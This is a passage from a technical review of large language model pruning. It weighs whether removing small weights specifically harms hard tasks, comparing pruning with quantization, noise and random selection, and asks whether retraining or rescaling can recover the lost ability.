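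The result matters for the junk DNA hypothesis because the two SparseGPT models started from identical weights and lost the same number of them. They differed only in which weights SparseGPT removed and how it adjusted the rest, yet at 60% sparsity one often finished competition problems and the other almost never did. Magnitude pruning uses no calibration data, so it would remove the same weights from this model whatever kind of reasoning its users needed.

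## Whether the loss is specific to small weights

Hard tasks may fail first under any comparable damage, not only when a model loses the small weights that Yin and colleagues consider essential to those tasks. To test this, researchers have to damage a model in other ways, such as removing different weights or disturbing all of them, and check whether hard tasks still fail first.

### How small errors compound

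Suppose that a task takes $n$ steps, that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and that one wrong step spoils the answer. The model then scores $p^n$. If damage lowers its accuracy per step from $p$ to $q$, the normalised drop is

$$1 - \left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{n}$$

The table shows what happens when accuracy per step falls from 99% to 97%.

| Steps | Score before | Score after | Normalised drop |
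|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 2% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 10% |
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 34% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 64% |

A one-step task loses 2% of its score and a twenty-step task loses about a third, whatever caused the fall from 99% to 97%.

In real problems, steps differ in difficulty and a model can correct some of its own mistakes. If it corrected half of them both before and after the damage, the twenty-step task would lose 18% instead of 34%. The one-step task would lose 1%, so the gap between the two tasks would remain large.

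Compounding may also explain why arithmetic accuracy fell by 68% and factual recall by only 44% when Jang and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B-Base to 70% sparsity. If every GSM8K problem took five equal steps, accuracy per step would have fallen from 97% to 78%, a relative loss of 20%, which is less than the loss in factual recall.

If the hypothesis is correct, removing small weights should therefore lower performance on a hard task more than other kinds of damage that cause the same loss on an easy task. A faster decline on hard tasks is not enough to support the hypothesis.

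### Quantization and low-rank compression

Yin and colleagues compared pruning with quantization, which stores every weight with fewer bits and so changes most weights slightly instead of deleting some. They used GPTQ, a method that rounds weights in turn and adjusts the ones still to come to compensate. They also tried low-rank compression, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple patterns and keeps only the $k$ strongest:

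$$W \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$, and the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ give its shape. They applied this uniformly to the matrices in Vicuna-7B's transformer layers, with $k$ between 4,000 and 100. The table lists the Spearman correlation between compression and damage for each method, with the hardest version of each task first.

| Task | Version | Pruning | GPTQ | Low-rank |
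|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | No passage | 0.996 | 0.799 | 0.899 |
| TriviaQA | 100% of the passage | 0.996 | 0.794 | 0.942 |
| TriviaQA | 60% | 0.975 | 0.399 | 0.905 |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 0.987 | 0.316 | 0.912 |
| MMLU | 4 options | 0.979 | 0.872 | 0.956 |
| MMLU | 3 options | 1.0 | 0.799 | 0.956 |
| MMLU | 2 options | 1.0 | 0.666 | 0.933 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that pruning, unlike quantization, reveals an order of difficulty. But a correlation for one version of a task does not show how far its score falls compared with another version's. If a method lowered the score on an easy task by 10%, 20% and 30% and the score on a hard task by 1%, 2% and 3%, both correlations would be 1, although the easy task's losses were ten times as large.

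The GPTQ figures may even support the opposite conclusion. In both settings, the correlation is lowest on the easiest version and highest on the hardest. This is the pattern to expect if quantization did real harm to hard tasks but barely affected easy ones, whose scores varied at random. Yin and colleagues' report that some quantization improved performance fits this reading. The evidence is weak either way, because a correlation over a few levels of compression is very sensitive to noise. With four levels, swapping two neighbouring scores lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

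Low-rank compression gives correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it behaves more like pruning than quantization. It changes both large and small weights, so a steady decline can occur without specifically removing small weights. It does discard the weakest part of each matrix, but that part consists of weak patterns spread over many weights.

In later tests on reasoning models, quantization did lower scores more on harder tasks. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on AIME, MATH-500 and GSM8K, which it ranks in that order from hardest to easiest. Guessing almost never works on any of the three. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at full precision and after GPTQ reduced the weights to 3 bits, for four models that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

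| Model | AIME | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 21.7 → 10.0 | 84.4 → 71.6 | 84.6 → 75.7 |
| Qwen, 7B | 45.0 → 35.8 | 94.6 → 91.2 | 91.4 → 90.3 |
| LLaMA, 8B | 34.2 → 15.0 | 89.6 → 56.2 | 88.8 → 48.3 |
| LLaMA, 70B | 59.2 → 40.0 | 96.0 → 92.0 | 94.1 → 92.6 |

The 7B Qwen model lost 20% of its AIME score, 4% of its MATH-500 score and 1% of its GSM8K score. The 1.5B and 70B models also lost the most on AIME and the least on GSM8K. The 8B LLaMA model lost the most on AIME (56%) too, but it lost more on GSM8K (46%) than on MATH-500 (37%). Three other models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, lost at most 7% on any of these tests. The AIME test used here has only 120 problems, so small differences on it mean little.

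*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern within a single set of mathematics problems. Quantization had little effect on the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models at the two easiest of five difficulty levels but lowered it much more at the other three. At the hardest level, the loss could exceed 6–10 percentage points even in larger models.

Quantization and pruning lowered the 7B Qwen model's scores by similar amounts. The model lost 33% of its AIME score and 28% of its LiveCodeBench score when AWQ, another quantization method, reduced its weights to 3 bits. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, it lost 29% of its score on each test after SparseGPT removed half of its weights. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of problems and SparseGPT does not select weights by size alone.

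These results favour the simpler explanation, that performance on hard tasks drops first under many kinds of damage. But quantization is an imperfect control, because rounding also erases small weights. With 3 bits, a weight can take only eight values, which Liu and colleagues space evenly over the range of each group of 128 weights. If the weights follow a normal distribution, that range is about 5.2 standard deviations, so neighbouring values are about 0.74 standard deviations apart. Plain rounding then sets the smallest 29% of weights, those within 0.37 standard deviations of zero, to zero. If small weights held what hard tasks need, 3-bit quantization would destroy much of it too.

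The same calculation may explain why Yin and colleagues saw no smooth order under quantization. Plain rounding to 8, 4 and 3 bits produces about as much total squared error as removing the smallest 4%, 27% and 44% of the weights, respectively. Going straight from 8 bits to 4 would therefore skip the equivalent of roughly 10–15% sparsity, where they found that pruning begins to do harm.

### Noise in every weight

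Adding random noise avoids choosing weights at all. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved all of a model's weights $\theta$ in a random direction:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Every weight received noise with the same standard deviation, $\alpha$. As the noise increased, larger models' scores stayed almost flat and then collapsed, a shape the researchers call a basin. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, solved 88% of the programming problems in HumanEval without noise, 80% at $\alpha = 0.003$, 45% at 0.005 and none at 0.006.

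Chen and colleagues observe that models tend to tolerate more noise on easier tasks such as MMLU than on harder ones such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both tests offer four options per question, so chance scores do not explain the gap. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern when pruning small weights, but noise does not specifically target those weights.

Difficulty alone does not determine which abilities fail first, however. Qwen2.5-7B lost its ability to write programs at lower noise than its ability to answer MMLU questions, although without noise it scored higher on HumanEval (88%) than on MMLU (76%). A program needs many correct tokens in a row, so compounding errors could explain this. Training also matters. Resistance to harmful requests withstood as much noise as MMLU performance in the Llama and Qwen models, but much less in a Mistral model.

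Yin and colleagues suggest their own explanation in terms of basins. They fine-tuned a dense model and a pruned one on the same task, then tested models part of the way between the two:

$$\tilde\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pruned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{dense}}$$

The loss hardly rose along the way on easier tasks but rose significantly on harder ones, and they conclude that small weights keep a model in the right basin for hard tasks. Their text lists RTE among the easy tasks, although it is harder than QNLI, the task they pair it with, by their own difficulty scores. They did not repeat the test after removing other weights. Models have narrower basins on harder tasks even under random noise, so other damage might produce the same barrier.

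Noise has the same weakness as quantization. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 barely changes a weight of 0.05 but is typically larger than a weight of 0.001, so noise strong enough to hurt a model also scrambles its smallest weights. A cleaner test would add noise only to the larger weights, but Chen and colleagues did not separate the weights by size.

### Removing the same number of different weights

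Pruning methods that remove the same number of weights can do very different amounts of harm. In one LLM-KICK experiment, Jaiswal and colleagues pruned Vicuna-13B by 46%, leaving 7 billion parameters, the same number as Vicuna-7B. The table shows the MMLU scores and how far each is above the 25% expected from guessing.

| Model | MMLU | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, magnitude | 31.7% | 6.7 |
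| 13B, Wanda | 45.3% | 20.3 |
| 13B, SparseGPT | 46.3% | 21.3 |
| 7B, dense | 46.7% | 21.7 |

Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that pruning the larger model brings no benefit over using the smaller one. The gap between magnitude pruning and Wanda is more relevant to the role of small weights. Removing the smallest weights left a third as much measurable ability as removing the same number by Wanda's rule.

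Wanda also removes mostly small weights, so its selection probably overlaps heavily with that of magnitude pruning. The extra harm from magnitude pruning must come from the weights on which the two methods differ, chiefly small weights on large inputs, which Wanda keeps. The MMLU scores therefore suggest that some small weights matter a great deal and many others hardly matter, not that small weights are especially valuable in general. SparseGPT's result is weaker evidence about the removed weights because that method also adjusts the remaining ones.

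The comparison doesn't include an easy task alongside MMLU, so the result may have little to do with difficulty. Magnitude pruning may instead have damaged the model's general ability to read a question and choose a letter. The result also applies only to fairly heavy pruning. At the lower sparsities where Jaiswal and colleagues first found losses, magnitude pruning did about as well as the other methods.

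The mismatch between the number of weights removed and the harm done is even larger in OPT-175B. Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning could remove at most 10% of its weights before performance suffered significantly, while SparseGPT could remove up to 60% for a comparable rise in perplexity. A fair test of small weights therefore has to match the damage done, not just the number of weights removed.

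### Random and reversed selection

If every part of a network mattered equally, a random choice of what to remove would do as well as a careful one. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, tested this by removing feed-forward neurons from four Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics or programming. They ranked each neuron $n$ by how much more active it was on the model's speciality than on passage-based questions and everyday dialogue:

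$$S_n = \frac{\mu_{\text{target},n} - \mu_{\text{other},n}}{\sigma_n}$$

The two $\mu$ terms are the neuron's average activity on each kind of prompt, and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation over all prompts. Removing the 10% of neurons with the lowest scores reduced the 7B mathematics model's GSM8K accuracy from 94.5% to 92.2%. Removing neurons at random, repeated with two seeds, did more harm at every level in all four models. Removing the highest-scoring neurons first brought the models close to failure at 5% and to complete collapse near 10%.

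The effects on the other tasks count against the idea that any damage hurts hard tasks first. Reversed selection destroyed mathematical and programming ability but left the models' answers in dialogue and on passages relatively close to the originals. Removing the low scorers preserved most of the specialised ability but changed the dialogue and passage answers more. Siam and colleagues measured accuracy on the specialised tasks and similarity to the original answers on the others, so the sizes of the losses can't be compared between the two kinds of task. But within each measure, which ability suffered depended on which neurons were removed.

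Knowledge or skill can therefore depend on particular parts of a network, as the junk DNA hypothesis requires. But the experiment does not show that those parts have small weights, because Siam and colleagues ranked neurons by their activity rather than the size of their weights.

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed whole attention heads or feed-forward neurons from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, choosing them either by magnitude or at random. They tested whether the model could work out which of two named people had received something. The table shows their results at 30% sparsity.

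| Removed | Selection | Correct answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| Neurons | Magnitude | 17.7% | 74.6 |
| Neurons | Random | 35.6% | 102.1 |
| Heads | Magnitude | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| Heads | Random | 36.4% | 140.1 |

Removing neurons by magnitude harmed task performance more than removing them at random, even though perplexity rose less. This would be the kind of evidence the hypothesis needs if the removed neurons had the smallest weights, but the paper is inconsistent about which neurons were removed. According to its methods section, they were the ones with the smallest weights, but its explanation of the results depends on their having the largest.

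The comparison has other problems, so the study deserves little weight on this question. Faumi and Sumanathilaka ranked neurons by magnitude across the whole model but drew random ones separately from each layer, so the two selections could also differ in which layers they damaged most. They used a single random seed, and the result was reversed for attention heads.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published the comparison that would settle whether the loss is specific to small weights. Researchers would make several damaged copies of one dense model: one without its smallest weights, one without randomly chosen weights, one without its largest weights, and one with added noise. They would then test every copy on easy and hard tasks.

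The copies need comparable overall damage. One option is to match the total squared size of the change. The matching amounts in the table come from the normal-distribution formula for $s(t)$, the smallest weights' share of all the weights' total squared size.

| Smallest weights removed | Share of squared size | Random weights removed | Largest weights removed | Noise, relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
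| 10% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.003% | 2% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.12% | 12% |
| 50% | 7% | 7% | 0.8% | 27% |

The last column gives the standard deviation of the noise as a percentage of the standard deviation of the weights. Removing the smallest 30% of the weights matches removing a random 1.5%, or about one in 800 starting with the largest. Real weights include more extreme values than a normal distribution, so researchers would need to calculate these amounts from the model itself.

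A further copy could keep the smallest 30% of weights unchanged, with noise of about 14% added to the rest to produce the same total squared change. If hard tasks still failed first, damage to small weights could not be the cause.

Equal squared size produces equal errors in a layer's output only if the inputs are about equally large, and often they are not. A second version of the experiment could match perplexity instead, but two copies with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can still do. Subramanian and colleagues set to zero a few weights in OLMo-7B that earlier work had identified as critical "super weights". Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, yet accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In five other models, removing weights chosen by magnitude had no measurable effect, so size alone did not identify such critical weights.

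Researchers could increase each kind of damage gradually and plot the drop in accuracy on a hard task against the drop on an easy one, both corrected for guessing. This would avoid relying on a single match. If the curves for all kinds of damage coincided, the order in which the tasks fail would depend on the tasks rather than the kind of damage. If removing small weights reduced hard-task accuracy more than other damage did for the same drop on the easy task, small weights would have a special role.

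The weights for the random copy also need to be chosen carefully. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a suitable control from a different setting, which tested whether 1,000 targeted weights mattered for reasons other than their size or location. The researchers sorted the weights in each matrix into ten groups by magnitude, then randomly drew as many other weights from each group as the targeted set had in that group. The random set therefore had nearly the same magnitudes as the targeted set and exactly the same number of weights in each matrix.

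To test whether size itself matters, researchers could compare two sets of weights from the same matrices with equal Wanda scores, one of small weights on large inputs and one of large weights on small inputs. By Wanda's measure, the two sets would contribute about equally to the output. If removing the small weights harmed hard tasks more than easy ones, and removing the large weights did not, then size would matter in its own right.

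## Whether further training restores what was removed

Yin and colleagues claim in the title of their 2024 paper that removing small weights irreversibly harms performance on difficult tasks. Anyone who kept a copy of the dense model can put the old weights back, so the claim must be about what further training of the remaining weights can recover. "Irreversible" could still mean three different things.

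It could mean only that one particular fine-tuning run failed. In the notation used earlier for essential sparsity, a recovery run $R$ fails if

$$\mathcal{E}\big(R(m \odot \theta)\big) < \mathcal{E}(\theta) - \epsilon$$

If one training run fails to restore what was removed, another with more data or better settings might still succeed. A stronger claim is that no run within a reasonable budget would succeed, which depends on what counts as reasonable. The strongest claim is that the information is gone, meaning that nothing in the remaining weights favours the right answer over the wrong ones, and the model can only get it back from new training text or the dense model.

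A model may need only a few passes over one sentence to relearn a fact it had lost. Successful retraining is therefore strong evidence that information survived only if the retraining didn't supply that information itself. A failed training run is weak evidence that information is gone, because a badly chosen run may fail to bring back an ability that survives in the weights.

### Deleting small weights and letting them regrow

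Yin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa in four ways that differ only in how they treat the small weights. In all four, the large weights start from their pre-trained values and can change during fine-tuning.

| Version | Small weights at the start | Small weights during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Pre-trained values | Free to change |
| Dense, partly frozen | Pre-trained values | Fixed |
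| Pruned | Zero | Fixed at zero |
| Pruned and regrown | Zero | Gradually allowed to change |

Comparing the dense version with the partly frozen one shows whether the small weights need to adapt to the new task. The small weights don't change during fine-tuning in either the partly frozen or the pruned version, so any difference between those two must come from the pre-trained values. Letting the pruned weights become nonzero again tests whether fine-tuning can replace those values.

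Freezing the smallest 90% of the weights did not reduce performance on SST-2 (judging sentiment), MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another) or QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question). On CoLA, CSQA and WinoGrande, which Yin and colleagues consider harder, freezing up to 70% caused no visible drop. Both versions that kept the pre-trained values did better than both versions that deleted them, and regrowth did not close the gap. Yin and colleagues call the model RoBERTa-Large in the text but RoBERTa-Base in the caption of one of the two result figures.

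The experiment shows that the pre-trained values of these weights are useful and that the weights are more than spare capacity for fine-tuning. But at such high percentages, many of the deleted weights are not especially small. If the weights are normally distributed, the smallest 70% account for 22% of the total squared size and the smallest 90% account for 56%. Deleting that much of a model would probably cause lasting harm whichever weights were chosen, and the experiment did not test deleting other weights instead.

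### What a small training set can teach

Fine-tuning could hardly have rebuilt everything that pre-training had stored in those weights. RoBERTa's pre-training used about 160 gigabytes of text, whereas CoLA's training set has about 8,500 sentences, well under a megabyte. If pruning destroys knowledge of a rare grammatical construction that those sentences don't contain, fine-tuning on them won't restore it.

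Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Compressing BERT*. They pruned BERT by magnitude, continued its pre-training for 90,000 steps and then fine-tuned it on five language tasks. During fine-tuning, they kept the pruned weights at zero in one version and let them change again in another. Comparing the two separates the effect of losing stored information from the effect of having fewer adjustable weights.

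Removing the first 30–40% of weights made no difference to any task. Between 40% and 60% sparsity, models whose removed weights could regrow did as badly as those whose removed weights stayed at zero, so the missing information was the main problem. From 70% upwards, letting the weights regrow recovered some accuracy, mostly on MNLI and QQP, the two tasks with the most training data. The models with regrown weights fitted their training examples as well as the dense model did, but were less accurate on new ones. Gordon and colleagues attribute this to the much smaller task datasets containing less information than the pre-training text.

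Their explanation also fits the difference that Yin and colleagues found between easy and hard tasks. The three tasks on which freezing 90% of the weights did not reduce performance have between 67,000 and 393,000 training examples. CoLA and CSQA have fewer than 10,000 each, and WinoGrande has about 40,000. When a task has little training data, performance depends more on knowledge already stored in the model, so deleting weights could do more damage even if the task were no harder in any other way. Gordon and colleagues found that pruning a further 30% of BERT's weights lowered scores by about one point on QQP and ten on CoLA, but they could not tell how much of the difference came from dataset size.

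Fine-tuning barely changes how the weights rank by magnitude, which helps explain why freezing most of them does so little harm. In the BERT experiments, the set of weights that magnitude pruning would select changed by less than 6% during fine-tuning.

Researchers could test whether pruning erased particular facts by collecting facts that a pruned model no longer gives correctly, fine-tuning it on half of them and testing it on the other half. If the model improved on held-out facts unrelated to the training facts, that would mean it still stored them in some form. If it recovered only the facts it was retrained on, the rest would probably be gone. None of the six tasks in the four-way experiment allows this test, because none has a separate set of facts that RoBERTa knew before pruning.

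### The path between the two models

The interpolation test described earlier is the other evidence that Yin and colleagues offer for lasting damage. It looks for a loss barrier, which is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between the dense and pruned models exceeds a simple blend of the losses at its two ends:

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Big[ L(\tilde\theta_\alpha) - (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta_{\text{dense}}) - \alpha\, L(\theta_{\text{pruned}}) \Big]$$

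If the pruned model is worse, the loss must rise somewhere along the line between the two models, so the weighted average of their losses is subtracted to isolate any additional rise. Such a barrier suggests that the two models are in different basins.

The paper compares QQP with STS-B and QNLI with RTE. Its text lists RTE as easy, although its table ranks RTE as harder than QNLI (9.9% against −3.5%). The text most likely should have named QNLI instead. If the path was in fact flat for RTE and not for QNLI, one of the two comparisons would contradict the hypothesis.

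Even on the favourable reading, a barrier on a straight line does not show that the damage is permanent. Two networks can perform equally well with a barrier between them, and a curved path may avoid it. Dataset size is again a possible explanation, because RTE and STS-B have far fewer examples than the tasks they are paired with. Gordon and colleagues left both out of their study because results on such small datasets tend to be noisy.

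### Repairs that add almost no information

Some of the damage from pruning disappears without any training. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction*, start from the observation that deleting weights makes a layer's outputs too weak and that this distortion builds up from layer to layer. Their correction rescales the surviving weights so that each column of a matrix regains its original spread. If $W$ is the dense matrix, $\widetilde{W}$ the pruned one and $\mu_j$ the mean of column $j$ in the dense matrix, then

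$$\widetilde{W}_{ij} \;\leftarrow\; \mu_j + s_j\,(\widetilde{W}_{ij} - \mu_j), \qquad s_j = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (W_{ij} - \mu_j)^2}{\sum_i (\widetilde{W}_{ij} - \mu_j)^2}}$$

The correction limits how large $s_j$ can be, repeats the procedure for the rows and sets the pruned weights back to zero. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it needs a mean and a spread for each row and column of the dense matrix, which is 16,384 numbers, or one for every 1,024 weights. After magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity, normally distributed weights would need to grow by only about 4%.

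The table shows the perplexity of five of the nine models they tested, at 50% sparsity.

| Model | Dense | Wanda | Wanda, corrected | Magnitude | Magnitude, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.12 | 6.41 | 6.27 | 14.90 | 11.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.14 | 9.86 | 8.22 | 310.68 | 735.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.86 | 5.80 | 6.83 | 10.58 | 9.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.85 | 10.60 | 7.75 | 395.41 | 174.24 |
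| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.88 | 5.22 | 4.80 | 734.04 | 112.79 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the correction removed about three quarters of the rise in perplexity that Wanda had caused. A few scaling factors cannot store knowledge of language, so the surviving weights must still have held whatever the correction restored.

The share of the perplexity increase that the correction removes varies greatly. It removed only about a tenth of the increase in Llama-2-7B under Wanda, and it made Llama-3-70B worse. With magnitude pruning, it helped five of the nine models and harmed the other four. Even where it helped most, it left some magnitude-pruned models with perplexities above 100.

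The accuracy results are harder to interpret. On fairly easy tasks, the correction raised the accuracy of Wanda-pruned Qwen2.5-7B from 58.8% to 67.1%, compared with 72.2% for the dense model. But it raised Llama-2-7B from 56.2% to 61.4%, which is above the dense model's 59.7%. The dense and uncorrected figures for Llama-2-7B match those in Sun and colleagues' Wanda paper, so Yu and colleagues may have taken them from there and tested the corrected model in a different setup. They did not test factual recall or multi-step reasoning, so their results don't show how much of the loss on hard tasks rescaling could repair.

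*The Benchmark Illusion* provides similar evidence without changing the weights after pruning. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B questions in nine languages, each with a passage containing the answer. Pruning half the weights with Wanda lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always chose its most probable next token. They then sampled ten answers to each question. At least one was right for 57.0% of the questions before pruning and 56.3% afterwards, so the pruned model could still produce right answers to nearly as many questions but ranked them lower.

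One worked example in the prompt reduced the gap between the dense and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 percentage points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example may have helped partly by showing the expected format. In Bengali and Telugu, ten randomly sampled answers included a correct one for only 12% of the questions the pruned model had got wrong, so more of that ability may have been lost. Smaller Qwen models also became worse at recognising the right answer in a list. Every question came with a passage, so these results are about reading and answering, and facts stored in the weights may behave differently.

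Activation steering, which recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost on MATH-500, also worked without changing any weights.

### What retraining costs

Researchers can often recover much more by training the remaining weights, and this doesn't have to take much computation. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) repair a pruned model one block at a time. A block is one of the model's repeated units, each containing an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. They train each block's surviving weights to reproduce the unpruned block's output on calibration text, while the pruned weights stay at zero. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on seven fairly easy tests after pruning to the 2:4 pattern and repair with 256 passages of web text.

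| Model | Magnitude | Magnitude, repaired | Wanda | Wanda, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 47.5 | 49.0 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41.2 | 61.5 | 59.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 51.1 | 69.0 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

Before repair, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 18 points lower with magnitude pruning than with Wanda, and the magnitude-pruned version had a perplexity of about 6,000. After repair, the two versions had the same accuracy, and the magnitude-pruned version's perplexity had fallen to 10.2. Wanda mostly keeps small weights that act on large inputs. In this model, the weights that survived magnitude pruning could take over whatever those small weights had contributed to the seven tests. In LLaMA-2-7B, a gap of more than three points remained after repair.

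The 256 passages contain at most about a million tokens, a tiny fraction of the pre-training data. In another experiment, repairing Llama-3-8B at 50% sparsity took 1.4 hours and lowered its perplexity from 9.14 to 7.68, compared with 5.83 for the dense model. So a little training can recover much of the loss in general language ability and on easy tests. This doesn't show that the information survived pruning, because the dense model served as a teacher and supplied thousands of target values for every token.

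Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tried a repair that used much more compute and no teacher model. They trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, pruned half of its weights with Wanda and trained the rest on another 50 billion tokens. Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice and yes/no tests fell from 68.6% to 64.3% after pruning and rose to 68.1% after retraining. Perplexity rose from 9.0 to 15.0, then fell to 8.4, slightly better than before pruning.

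The retrained model had been trained on a quarter more text than the dense one, so a fair measure of recovery would compare it with a dense model trained on the same extra text, which might also have improved. As a control, Xu and colleagues gave the surviving weights random values and trained them from scratch, keeping the pruned weights at zero. After 50 billion tokens, this model reached 61.6%, below the pruned model's score before any retraining. Most of what the retrained model could do on these tests therefore came from the values of the weights that pruning had left.

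### Arithmetic after removing layers

Training has so far restored less of the lost performance on tasks that require calculation. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the layers from several models and then tried to repair them. Removing layers is structured pruning, so the study tests how well reasoning recovers from pruning in general, not what small weights do.

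In their most targeted experiment, the researchers had the unpruned model write eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem, then trained all the pruned model's remaining weights on those solutions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.3% before pruning, 0.9% after losing eight layers and 51.5% after fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 89.4%, 2.1% and 65.2% at the same stages. Mistral-7B reached only 11.3% after fine-tuning, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

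Training can produce higher scores than these. When Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned Llama model on the dense model's answers to a broad set of instructions, it reached about 60% on GSM8K, more than after training on GSM8K itself. A Mistral model that had lost seven layers instead of eight reached 28.5% after similar fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. This result isn't strictly comparable with the earlier Mistral score of 11.3%, but the gap suggests that the choice of training partly explains the lower score. Siam and colleagues also found that fine-tuning clearly improved mathematics and programming models from which they had removed neurons.

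A separate test required only single-digit answers. The researchers gave the models problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked whether the correct digit received the highest probability, so problems with stopping and errors that build up over many steps couldn't affect the score. After pruning, average accuracy across three models fell to 29%, and fine-tuning on the dense models' answers recovered only part of the loss, so pruning had damaged the calculation itself.

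The deficit persisted in a model that had received far more training. Nvidia made Minitron-4B-Depth by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, then distilled it, training it on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the dense model. On the single-digit problems, the dense model scored 58% and the pruned model 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Shrestha and colleagues report that the distilled model did not recover this ability even after they fine-tuned it further. It solved 23.9% of the GSM8K problems, about half the dense model's score.

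The Minitron result is the strongest evidence here that an ability can take a lot of training to restore, but it does not show that recovery is impossible. Some of the model's deficit may come from having half as many layers, and so fewer steps in which to calculate, rather than from missing information. Shrestha and colleagues call the result suggestive and note that Minitron's developers report better performance after further training that included worked examples in mathematics and programming.

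## Abilities and behaviours added by fine-tuning

Further training can also add abilities to an intact model. Developers commonly use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, and often follow it with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If a new ability depends mainly on changes to small weights, magnitude pruning might remove that ability before harming what the model learned in pre-training. Research on RLVR seems to support this, but it mostly measures which weights change, not the effect of removing them.

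### Small weights and small changes

A weight in a fine-tuned model is the sum of its pre-trained value and the change that fine-tuning made:

$$w_{\text{tuned}} = w_{\text{pre}} + \delta$$

If fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.5 to 0.501 and another from 0.0005 to 0.0015, both have changed by 0.001. Magnitude pruning ranks weights by their total size, so it would keep the first and set the second to zero, deleting the pre-trained 0.0005 along with the change. Undoing only the fine-tuning would return the second weight to 0.0005. Removing small weights is therefore a different experiment from removing small changes.

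The changes from fine-tuning are usually tiny compared with the weights. *AuroraRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning across distant computers, reports that most weights lie between 0.001 and 0.1, while most changes from a single training step lie between 0.0000001 and 0.000001.

### Movement pruning

Fine-tuning changes weights very little, so their size afterwards mostly reflects pre-training. Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020), in *Movement Pruning*, plotted BERT's weights before and after fine-tuning and found that they stayed close to their pre-trained values. The pre-trained weights therefore predict fairly well which weights magnitude pruning will remove after fine-tuning. Gordon and colleagues saw the same stability in their BERT experiments. They also found that pruning after fine-tuning worked no better than pruning before it, because fine-tuning had not distinguished the weights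 a task needed by making them larger.

Sanh and colleagues proposed keeping the weights that move away from zero during fine-tuning, whatever their size. Up to a constant factor, their score is

$$S_{ij} = -\sum_t \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right)^{(t)} W_{ij}^{(t)}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $t$ counts training steps. Training moves a weight against its gradient, so a step adds to the score when it pushes the weight away from zero and subtracts from it when it pushes the weight towards zero. This rule can remove a weight of 0.3 that is shrinking and keep a weight of 0.01 that is growing.

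Movement pruning worked much better than magnitude pruning at very high sparsity. With 3% of BERT's weights left, movement pruning scored 76.1% on MNLI and magnitude pruning 68.9%, compared with 84.5% for the dense model. But when more than 70% of the weights remained, magnitude pruning did better, with little or no loss in performance. In that range, a weight's pre-trained size was the better indicator of whether the tuned model could do without it. The range includes the sparsities where Yin and colleagues expect hard tasks to start failing, so the result is mild evidence against the idea that magnitude pruning removes tuned abilities first. The evidence is indirect because the researchers pruned gradually during fine-tuning, which gave the other weights time to adapt.

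### Which weights RLVR changes

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after further training. It counted a weight as unchanged if its stored 16-bit value was identical. The table shows some of the results.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 0.6% |
| Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 18.8% |
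| Qwen3-14B-Base | RLVR | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR | 79.9% |
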